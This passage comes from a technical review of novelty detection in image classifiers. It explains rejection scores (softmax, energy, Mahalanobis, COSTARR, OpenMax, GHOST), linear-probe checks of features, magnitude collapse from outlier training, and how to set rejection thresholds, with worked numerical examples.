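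They attributed the oracle's remaining error to indistinguishable features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate known from novel pictures. They then measured the effect of irrelevant features by giving Mahalanobis distance some help. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, on the known and novel features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. The total error of Mahalanobis distance then splits into three parts:

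$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC. If plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.70, the version with selected directions 0.82 and the oracle 0.90, the total error of 0.30 would be 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from other causes.

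In the real experiments, selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depend on the novel inputs, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what those inputs will be. For example, the 32 directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures.

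Scores computed from the logits also fail when novel and known inputs have indistinguishable features, and whenever a novel input fits one known label much better than the others. For example, ImageNet classifiers assigned about as much confidence to the striped patterns in the Textures collection as to ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### The usual remedies

Li and colleagues went through the common remedies and found a reason why each falls short:

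- Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped on some combinations of network and test set but not on others. When the features coincide, both scores fail together.
- Training the network to be unsure about a chosen set of outlier pictures improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by over 10%.
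- An extra "other" class worked only for things that resembled its training examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much the plausible models disagree. As the training data grow, that disagreement shrinks towards zero, although new classes are as likely to appear as before.

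Models that estimate the probability of an input, rather than its class, can fail to detect novelty well, even though they look more principled. Li and colleagues give a small example in which known inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the known data perfectly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the known data badly, but it ranks larger numbers as more novel, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. The second model is the better detector because the best ranking depends on where the novel inputs lie.

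Larger networks and more data helped, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested 12 networks on ImageNet-OOD, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which had learned its features without labels from a very large collection of pictures. Even with that network, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best of six ordinary scores did much worse than the oracle. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection improved roughly in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Detection jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the pictures used as novel inputs had come from that same collection.

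Accuracy on the known classes also does not reliably predict how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs when the architecture stays the same and only the training changes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that detection performance, averaged over 21 methods, first rose with accuracy and then fell. Some ways of improving a classifier may make it discard more of the information its labels do not need. That would explain the pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove it.

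A classifier's features are not guaranteed to register a new class, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, how much they miss ranges from almost everything in the three-class network to about 5% in the largest one. In the large networks, much of the error comes from scores that don't use information the features contain. The experiments support this narrower conclusion better than Li and colleagues' own, that using a classifier to detect new classes is "fundamentally flawed".

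### Information that small weights suppress

Rabinowitz and colleagues propose the attenuation hypothesis, which says that the weights that separate known classes also suppress information that would separate known from novel inputs. Each class has large weights for some features and weights close to zero for others. A wheel feature, for instance, is useful for recognising trucks, but its weight for "cat" may be tiny. If a novel object then activates the wheel feature strongly, the cat logit barely changes.

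In a made-up example with three features, for fur, ears and wheels, a typical cat produces the vector (5, 4, 0), and the weights for "cat" are (1, 1, 0.05). The cat's logit is 9. A furry toy on wheels produces (5, 4, 6), and its "cat" logit is 9.3, slightly higher than the cat's. The two vectors are clearly different, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of only 0.73. Multiplying each feature by its weight shrinks the toy's wheels feature from 6 to 0.3, so the vectors become (5, 4, 0) and (5, 4, 0.3), and their similarity rises to over 0.99.

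COSTARR, the method that Rabinowitz and colleagues built on this idea, works on a trained network without changing it:

1. Take the class with the highest logit, and multiply each feature by that class's weight.
2. Join the original features and the multiplied ones into a single vector, $C$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $C$ and $\mu$, the average of the same vector over training pictures that the network classified correctly as that class, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
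4. Multiply the result by the top logit, which they also rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

The final score is therefore

$$S = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C \cdot \mu}{\|C\|\,\|\mu\|}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the rescaled top logit. In the toy example, the similarity part is 1 for the cat and about 0.92 for the toy.

For one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large network, real pictures of the class had an average logit of 8.96, and novel pictures that the network assigned to it averaged 8.14. The COSTARR scores differed much more clearly, at 0.647 for the real pictures and 0.369 for the novel ones. The novel pictures came from NINCO, a collection whose makers took care to leave out ImageNet's classes.

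Rabinowitz and colleagues compared methods by their overall accuracy on a mixture of known and novel inputs, with a threshold chosen on other data. COSTARR came first with all five networks and on all four main sets of novel pictures, though usually by a small margin. On NINCO, it raised the best earlier accuracy from 0.758 to 0.788 with Hiera-H, from 0.675 to 0.693 with ResNet-50, and only from 0.755 to 0.756 with ConvNeXtV2-H.

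Tests of COSTARR's separate parts give mixed support to the attenuation hypothesis. The scores combine correct labelling and correct rejection over all thresholds. For ResNet-50 on NINCO, the original features alone scored 0.681, the multiplied features alone 0.365 and the complete method 0.699, as the hypothesis predicts. For Hiera-H, the scores were 0.809, 0.807 and 0.812, so the multiplied features alone did almost as well as the complete method. Much of COSTARR's advantage with Hiera-H seems to come from comparing an input with the average of its class.

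COSTARR uses information that ordinary scores ignore, but it cannot separate inputs whose features are indistinguishable, because every quantity in its formula depends on the feature vector. For example, if a dog and a cat produce the same feature vector, they get the same COSTARR score.

### Parts of the input that the network cannot explain

A way round this limit is to look again at the input itself. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, used B-cos networks, a type of network whose whole calculation for a given picture reduces to one linear formula. The weights of that formula, $\theta(x)$, serve as an explanation of the output, and training pushes them to line up with the parts of the picture that produced it. Whatever does not line up is, in their terms, unexplained. Their novelty score is

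$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\angle(\theta(x), x)$$

They added this to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance from an input's features to the two nearest training examples.

They tested anomaly detection with one normal class at a time. In the hardest test, the anomalies came from the most confusable class of another collection, such as wolves for a detector that had learned dogs. The combined score raised the result from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds against kangaroos. It made no difference for cats against rabbits or trucks against pickup trucks. They also reported up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, but they chose the thresholds using the correct answers.

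This method comes closest to detecting novelty itself, and it can locate small defects in manufactured parts. But Sivaprasad and Fritz chose which layer to use for the score based on the kind of anomaly. For defects, they compared the explanation with the pixels. For near novelty, such as wolves, they used one of the last layers, so the score could reflect only what the earlier layers had kept. A designer who does not know what kind of novelty to expect would not know which layer to use.

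For systems that locate objects as well as label them, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends reading the features just before the layers that exist only for the known classes, because nothing in training requires those layers to preserve what distinguishes an unknown object. In many such systems, the earlier layers come from a network pretrained on other data, and that network may have learned more than the current labels require.

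### Features from broad pretraining

Li and colleagues' argument depends on the training labels, so an obvious response is to learn the features from something other than those labels. Pretraining on a huge and varied collection, with no fixed list of classes, favours features that distinguish cats from dogs, even if the final system only needs to recognise cats.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a single Mahalanobis distance to the features of known pictures, ignoring their classes. The known pictures came from 200 ImageNet classes, and the novel ones from two difficult sets, SSB-hard and NINCO:

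| DINOv3 network | AUROC on SSB-hard | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.908 |

They also tried a more elaborate detector, which judges how typical a vector is by training a small diffusion model on the features. The two detectors' average AUROCs differed by 0.093 with the small network but by only 0.005 with the large one. Language models showed a similar trend. When Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3 to detect customer requests outside a list of known intents, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.856 with the smallest model to 0.903 with the largest.

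These results also change how to read Dietterich and Guyer's first prediction. Mahalanobis distance does well on features shaped by a broader task, so its very poor performance on networks trained only on the known classes was partly due to the features those networks had learned.

Broad pretraining is the best available answer to Li and colleagues, but an incomplete one. With an AUROC of 0.865, the detector still ranks about one pair in seven the wrong way round. And if a network was pretrained on a vast collection, its training data probably included many of the "novel" classes, without their labels. Such tests are therefore a fair guide to how a system will handle everyday objects that its designers left off the list of classes, but a weaker guide to how it will handle a newly discovered insect.

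*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if features learned without labels are statistically independent of the labels that define the known classes. The proof applies to training that keeps only the information needed for its own objective. For example, if a network pretrained on portraits learned about lighting and backgrounds but nothing about expressions, and the known classes were "smiling" and "neutral", its features could not distinguish a frowning face from either class. Complete independence is probably rare with broad pretraining, but a specialised task such as grading tissue samples could come close to it.

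### Running a linear probe

Anyone with access to a network's features can repeat the oracle experiment on their own system. The oracle is an example of a linear probe, a single layer trained on features that stay fixed. Researchers often use linear probes to judge features. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026), for example, trains one to separate normal machine sounds from anomalous ones. For a classifier, the check goes as follows:

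1. Choose some held-out classes that resemble the novel inputs the system is likely to meet. Make sure that the network did not train on them.
2. Collect new pictures of the known classes and pictures of the held-out ones, preferably from the same cameras. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise the camera.
3. Run all of them through the network and save the feature vectors.
4. Train the probe, $p(\text{novel} \mid z) = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)})$, on half of the vectors, where $w$ and $b$ are the numbers it learns.
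5. Measure its AUROC on the other half. With hundreds of features and few pictures, a probe can separate its own training examples perfectly by chance, so only the other half counts.
6. Measure the AUROC of the system's actual rejection score on the same half.

The probe's error, one minus its AUROC, estimates the lowest error that any score built on these features could reach for these held-out classes. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.80, an engineer should not expect a new score built on the same features to do much better.

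The floor is approximate because the probe can only draw a straight boundary. Suppose one feature is near 0 for known inputs and near −3 or 3 for novel ones. A linear probe cannot separate the two groups using this feature, even though distance from 0 separates them perfectly. If the probe does badly, it is therefore worth training a small network with one hidden layer on the same vectors before concluding that the features don't register novelty.

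The opposite result, in which the probe does well and the distance score does poorly, is common. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10. The probe reached 0.953, but the better of two standard distance scores reached only 0.635 on the same features. A distance score fitted to known data measures how far an input lies from that data and cannot give extra weight to the direction in which the novel inputs differ.

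For example, if a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs differ from known ones by 3 in just one of them, a probe that finds this feature gets an AUROC of about 0.98. The squared distance gets only about 0.58, because it adds up all 512 features and the random variation in the other 511 is much larger than the difference.

| Probe | Rejection score | Likely cause | What to try |
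|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | The features lack the difference | Auxiliary classes, broader pretraining or an earlier layer |
| Good | Poor | The score misses the difference | Another score, or known unknowns that resemble the expected novelty |
| Poor | Good | The difference is not linear | A probe with a hidden layer |
| Almost perfect | Worse than guessing | The held-out class was in the training data | Remove the class, retrain and test again |

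Balachandran found the last case by accident, in a test on scanned documents that treated memos as novel even though the network had trained on them. The detector's own data also included memos. The detector scored 0.326 on them, while the probe scored a perfect 1.000. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector scored 0.911 and the probe 0.985. A very high probe score is therefore a reason to check whether the training data included the supposedly novel inputs.

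A good result applies only to novel inputs like the ones in the test. Li and colleagues found that the directions that revealed one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect, so it is better to hold out several dissimilar groups of classes and report the probe's result for each. A harder test is to train the probe on some groups and test it on the rest. If its AUROC then drops sharply, the features may still contain the differences, but examples of some kinds of novelty are not enough to train a probe that detects others.

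## Choosing a rejection score and a threshold

Even when a network's features capture what is new about an input, the system still needs a rejection score that reflects it and a sensible threshold. Most scores assume either that novel inputs match every known class weakly or that they lie far from the training examples.

### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the problem its first formal statement in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They worked with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two groups of examples with a boundary. If a flat boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, everything on the dogs' side counts as "dog", including a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training data. They named the region far from the training data open space, and defined open space risk as

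$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. $S_o$ is a large ball that contains all the training examples of that class and the space around them, and $O$ is the open space inside it. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines $O$ as the part of the ball that is more than a distance $r$ from every training example. Since the integrals measure volume, the ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the training data.

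Suppose the only feature ranges from −100 to 100. The training examples fill the range from 4 to 6, and $r$ is 1, so everything outside 3 to 7 is open space. A classifier that accepts every value above 2 accepts a range of length 98, of which 94 is open space, so its risk is 94/98, or 96%. A classifier that accepts only values from 2 to 8 has a risk of 2/6, or 33%.

A classifier could reduce the open space risk $R_O$ to zero by accepting almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. They describe their formula for $R_O$ as only one possible definition. Nobody knows where novel inputs will appear, so the formula treats all parts of open space alike, although novel inputs surely appear in some parts more often than in others. Geng and colleagues call it a qualitative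 description for this reason.

The definition is most useful for distinguishing scores that limit the accepted region from scores that do not. Bendale and Boult proved that if a score is a sum of functions that decrease with distance from the training examples, the designer can make the open space risk as low as they want by choosing a suitable threshold. They warned that many rejection rules lack this guarantee, including a threshold on a neural network's output. They also warned that a threshold with zero risk may leave the classifier hardly able to generalise.

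Low open space risk protects only against inputs far from the training data, so it doesn't help a model reject a dog whose features match a cat's.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. It works to the extent that networks assign a lower top probability to novel inputs than to known ones. Its weakness is that softmax keeps only the differences between the logits and discards their overall level.

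The maximum logit, $\max_k \ell_k$, keeps their height as well. So does the energy score, which adds up the evidence for all the classes:

$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k / T}$$

$T$ is a constant that is usually 1. Many papers define energy with the opposite sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and then use $-E$ as the score. The table shows the three scores for four invented inputs to a network with the classes cat, truck and aeroplane:

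| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 8 | 8.00 |
| Something faintly like a cat | 4, −2, −3 | 99.7% | 4 | 4.00 |
| A cat sitting on a truck | 8, 8, 1 | 50.0% | 8 | 8.69 |
| Something like none of the three | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 1 | 1.68 |

The first two inputs have the same gaps between logits, so softmax gives both 99.7%, although the second's maximum logit is half the first's. A softmax threshold of 60% would make the opposite mistake by rejecting the cat on the truck, which contains two known classes, along with the input that matches nothing. The other two scores easily separate these last two inputs.

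The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_{\text{top}} = \ell_{\text{top}} - \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

so with $T = 1$, the log of the top probability is the maximum logit minus the energy score. The subtraction removes the overall height of the logits, which the other two scores share. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a known picture and a house number got softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

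This identity proves only that softmax discards some information, though *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) presents it as a proof that energy outperforms softmax. The discarded information helps only if novel inputs produce lower logits, which has to be tested by experiment. They do on ImageNet and on Places365, a large collection of scenes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports that the maximum logit beat the softmax probability on both datasets by all three of the paper's measures, an advantage that had not been obvious in earlier, smaller tests.

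None of these scores limits open space risk, because a logit can keep growing as the features move away from the training data. The maximum logit and the energy score also fail on partly hidden known objects and in networks where novel inputs produce long feature vectors.

### Scores computed from distances

The formula for Mahalanobis distance, with $\mu_c$ as the average feature vector of known class $c$, is

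$$d(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how the features normally vary around their class averages. Its inverse gives a deviation more weight in a feature that varies less. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

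This score limits the accepted region, but it did much worse than the top logit in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments. It also depends on the layer that supplies the features. A common remedy is to compute the distance at several layers and learn a weight for each from a sample of novel inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that the weights changed greatly with the sample. Early layers got the most weight for one collection of medical images, middle layers for another, and late layers for ImageNet. Two samples of near novelty for ImageNet also gave different weights.

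Krumpl and colleagues instead join the features of all the chosen layers into one vector and find the main directions in which known inputs vary. They multiply the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by the squared length of the remainder, the part of the vector those directions don't capture. With one fixed configuration and no novel examples, this gave the best average AUROC over natural, medical and industrial images. However, because the two terms are multiplied, an input with almost no remainder will score as familiar however far it lies along the main directions.

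Class averages describe a class poorly if it forms several clusters, such as cats seen from the front and from the side. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids averages by storing the feature vector $c_i$ of every training example and measuring how far the new input is from the closest one:

$$n(x) = \min_i \|z - c_i\|$$

Meyer and Drummond (2019) tested this in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, treating half the classes in each of three image collections as novel. On car models, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.903, against 0.833 for the softmax probability of an ordinary network. But they had also trained their network to place pictures of the same class close together, and using that network's highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.890. Most of the gain therefore came from the training rather than the distance score.

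A single odd training example can make a novel input look familiar. If the three nearest training examples are at distances 0.5, 6 and 7, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0.5, but the other two distances suggest that the input is far from almost all the training examples. A later version therefore uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. In this example, that distance is 7 when $k = 3$.

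Novel inputs that closely resemble known ones are still hard to detect with this kind of score. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed nearest-neighbour distance on two numbers per picture, both taken from an image-generating model. The method needs only about 100 known pictures for each new task. Its AUROC averaged 0.937 over twelve pairs of image collections, but was 0.547 with CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as novel.

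Some newer scores combine logits with features. PostMax converts its ratio of the top logit to the feature norm (the length of the feature vector) into a probability. GHOST divides the top logit by the sum of the features' deviations from the class average:

$$\text{GHOST}(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{top}}}{\sum_d |z_d - \mu_d| / \sigma_d}$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the average and standard deviation of feature $d$ over correctly classified training examples of the top class. If two inputs have the same top logit but one deviates twice as much from its class, its score is half as high.

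### OpenMax step by step

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a trained network. OpenMax measures distances between whole lists of logits. A picture of a real hammerhead shark raises the scores for other sharks and for whales in a characteristic pattern, and other pictures with a high "hammerhead" score often lack the rest of that pattern.

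1. For each class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values. It yields a function $F_k(d)$, the estimated probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $k$.
3. For a new input, rank the classes by logit. For the class at rank $i$ among the top $\alpha$ (Bendale and Boult used 10), compute $\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i(d_i)$. All other classes keep $\omega = 1$.
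4. Multiply each logit by its $\omega$, and give everything that this removes to a new "unknown" logit, $\ell_0 = \sum_i \ell_i (1 - \omega_i)$.
5. Apply softmax to the new logits, including $\ell_0$. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is below a threshold.

The paper's printed formula for $\omega$ has $e^{-(\ldots)}$ in place of $F$. That quantity shrinks with distance, so implementing the formula as printed would penalise typical inputs instead of outliers. The paper's text describes the version above.

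Suppose the logits are 8 for cat, 2 for truck and 1 for aeroplane, and $\alpha = 3$, so the factors in step 3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the input's outlier probability is 0.96 for cat and 0.9 for truck, the cat logit falls from 8 to 2.88, the truck logit falls from 2 to 1.4, and "unknown" receives the total reduction, 5.72. After softmax, "unknown" has 92.5% of the probability and cat has 5.4%. If the outlier probability for cat is instead 0.03, as it might be for a typical cat, cat has 99.7%.

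Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 15,000 pictures of other classes and 15,000 fooling images like those Nguyen and colleagues made. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. They also proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open space risk, measured in logit space.

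Bendale and Boult, who introduced OpenMax, acknowledged that it will probably accept new classes that differ only slightly from known ones, such as another species of shark, because their patterns of logits are too similar. Others have had mixed results with OpenMax. In Meyer and Drummond's tests, it raised open-set accuracy over an ordinary softmax threshold from 73.3% to 75.2% on cars and from 64.7% to 68.9% on birds, but lowered it from 78.7% to 75.9% on flowers.

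### Training with known unknowns

All of these scores work on a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to train the network with known unknowns, so that its outputs for unfamiliar inputs are easier to recognise. There are three common ways to do this.

Outlier exposure keeps the usual loss for known examples and adds a penalty that is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on a known unknown:

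$$L = L_{\text{known}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{known unknowns}} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k \right]$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5 for images. A network can most easily give all classes equal probability by producing a feature vector close to zero, which makes every logit close to zero too. The penalty therefore shrinks the feature norm, even though the norm doesn't appear in the formula.

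Dhamija and colleagues proposed the Objectosphere loss, which explicitly shrinks the feature vector $z$ of each known unknown by adding a penalty of $\|z\|^2$. It also adds a penalty of $\max(0, \xi - \|z\|^2)$ for each known example, which pushes $\|z\|^2$ up towards $\xi$, a minimum that the designer chooses.

An extra class leaves the loss unchanged. The network simply gets one more output, and engineers label every known unknown with it.

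Some variants use other scores. For example, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one that uses the energy score and penalises any known unknown whose energy falls below a chosen margin.

### Magnitude collapse

Researchers have usually tested a training method and a scoring method together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for the results. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) split every system into two stages. The first trains the network and produces features, logits and probabilities. The second turns these into a class and a score. They tested all 25 combinations of five training methods and five scores.

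The five training methods were ordinary training, outlier exposure, Objectosphere, training with an extra class, and ARPL, which needs no known unknowns and learns for each class a point that represents everything else. The five scores were the softmax probability, the maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. Scores for the network with an extra class used only the values of the known classes.

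For the small tests, the researchers used four classes from CIFAR-10 as the known classes, 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100 as novel inputs, and the same number of other classes as known unknowns. The large tests used three divisions of ImageNet's classes. The known unknowns hardly resemble the known classes in the first division, but closely resemble them in the second and third. The researchers trained every network from scratch so that none could have seen the novel classes in pretraining.

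The table gives their results on a scale of 0 to 100. The measure, averaged over all thresholds, is higher when a system accepts known inputs with the right label and rejects novel ones. The first four columns of results use the softmax probability as the rejection score.

| Training | CIFAR, 50 novel classes | ImageNet, first division | ImageNet, second | ImageNet, third | ImageNet, third, with PostMax |
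|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| ARPL | 90.6 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| Extra class | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

On CIFAR, all three methods that use known unknowns gain nearly six points over ordinary training. This gain disappears on the third division of ImageNet. When PostMax is used there, outlier exposure and Objectosphere do about two points worse than ordinary training, while the extra class does slightly better.

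Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere train the network to give known unknowns a feature norm near zero. If some known unknowns look like a known class, shrinking their feature vectors also shrinks those of the known class. The known class's vectors then overlap near zero with those of known unknowns, novel inputs and other known classes. No score can separate the overlapping vectors, and scores that depend on the feature norm are affected most.

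The effect also appeared with handwritten characters. The ten digits were the known classes, the letters a to m were known unknowns, and n to z were novel. The known unknowns therefore included "l" and "i", which can look just like a 1 when handwritten. After ordinary training, the system accepted and correctly labelled between 94.1% and 97.6% of the 1s, depending on the score. This fell to between 58.1% and 88.7% after Objectosphere training, and to between 65.7% and 86.6% after outlier exposure. Both methods stayed above 96% for the digits other than 1 and 9, so an average over all digits would have hidden most of the drop.

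The extra class works differently because the usual loss wants one output close to 100% for every example, including the known unknowns. That usually takes a long feature vector. With $C$ outputs, class $c$ is certain to get a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ if

$$\|z\| > \frac{\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \log(C-1)}{\|w_c\|\cos\theta_c - \max_{j \neq c} \|w_j\|\cos\theta_j}$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$ and $\theta_c$ is its angle to the feature vector. For 99% confidence with 11 outputs, the top line is 4.6 + 2.3 = 6.9. If the bottom line is 0.5, a norm of 13.8 is enough. Training therefore pushes the norms up for known and unknown examples alike, whereas a vector of zero satisfies outlier exposure perfectly. Somewhat surprisingly, the known unknowns and the novel inputs still ended up with shorter vectors than the known classes, so scores such as PostMax and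 GHOST kept working.

The formula explains the pressure on the norms but does not guarantee that the network will still recognize every known class. In the handwriting test, the network with an extra class got between 67.0% and 94.8% of the 1s right, depending on the rejection score. With the worst score, it did almost as badly as outlier exposure. A network that has learned to call an "l" unknown will sometimes call a 1 unknown too, whatever happens to the norms.

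The case for the extra class also weakens when the system has to use a single threshold. Van den Bergh and colleagues chose one on validation data and measured accuracy, weighting known and novel inputs equally. On the second division, the extra class with the softmax score reached 65.2%, against 76.4% for ordinary training. GHOST raised these figures to 79.0% and 80.0%, with ordinary training still ahead, and ARPL with GHOST was best at 80.5%. The extra class came out ahead on the other two divisions, though on the third its best result was 79.4% against 79.1% for ordinary training, both with PostMax. An extra class is therefore better paired with a score other than the softmax probability.

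### Why the small tests misled

The small tests were misleading about scores as well as training. With an ordinary network and a threshold set to accept 1% of novel inputs, replacing the softmax probability with GHOST cut the share of known inputs accepted and labelled correctly from 54.2% to 11.6% on CIFAR with 50 novel classes. On the first division of ImageNet, the same change raised that share from 53.4% to 71.4%. A designer who had tested only on CIFAR would therefore have rejected GHOST, the best score for ImageNet.

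Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small benchmarks with known unknowns do not predict performance at large scale. Size does not seem to be the cause, though, because their handwriting test is also small and shows the collapse clearly. The collapse did not appear in the CIFAR tests because their known unknowns were too easy to tell from the known classes. A small test can be informative if its known unknowns resemble the known classes as closely as they will in use.

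The researchers also repeated the experiment on the second division with a transformer and found broadly the same pattern. When they trained without known unknowns, the effect of the score hardly depended on the training method. On the first division, for example, GHOST added 1.5 points to both ordinary training and ARPL. An engineer training without known unknowns can therefore choose the score and the training method separately.

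These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that an extra class catches only inputs that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues used only two classes of known unknowns for a wide range of novel inputs. In the harder ImageNet tests, the known unknowns and the novel inputs were related by design, and Li and colleagues expect the method to work in that case. They call an extra class the most natural way to give a classifier the option it lacks, provided its examples represent the inputs to come. Even under these favourable conditions, the gain on the third division was under one point with PostMax.

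A designer can reasonably start with ordinary training and compare several scores, including one that uses the feature norm. An extra class is worth adding when the designer can collect examples close to the expected novel inputs, such as the leaves and small rocks found among stream insects. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere are risky when the collected examples look like a known class.

### Setting the threshold

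The usual way to set the threshold uses only known inputs. For example, one can score 1,000 known inputs that the network has not trained on, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the 51st lowest, which rejects the 50 inputs below it, or 5%. Training examples would give a misleading threshold because the network has already fitted them. With the nearest-neighbour distance, each would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

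The designer could instead choose the threshold that best separates known inputs from a sample of unfamiliar ones. How well that threshold works in use depends on how well the sample represents the unknowns the model will meet. Bendale and Boult remark that nobody can optimise a threshold over all possible unknowns, and they used such samples only for rough calibration. If the network was trained on the same kinds of unfamiliar input as those in the sample, it will reject them more easily than novel inputs, and the threshold may be too lenient.

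An overall rejection rate of 5% can hide large differences between classes. With ten equally common classes, a system that rejects 41% of one class and 1% of each of the others rejects 5% overall. Computing the rate for each class is therefore worthwhile, as is setting a separate threshold for each predicted class where the rates differ widely.

The threshold fixes two rates: the share of known inputs that the system wrongly rejects and the share of novel inputs that it catches. Neither tells the people who review rejected inputs how many will really be novel. That also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose that 1% of inputs are novel, and that the system catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of known inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

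- 100 are novel, and the system rejects 80 of them.
- 9,900 are known, and the system rejects 495 of them.
- Of the 575 rejected inputs, 80 are novel, which is about 14%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, $c$ the share of those that the system catches and $a$ the share of known inputs that it wrongly rejects, then

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) a}$$

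With the same detector and threshold, the answer changes enormously with $\pi$:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of rejected inputs that are novel |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

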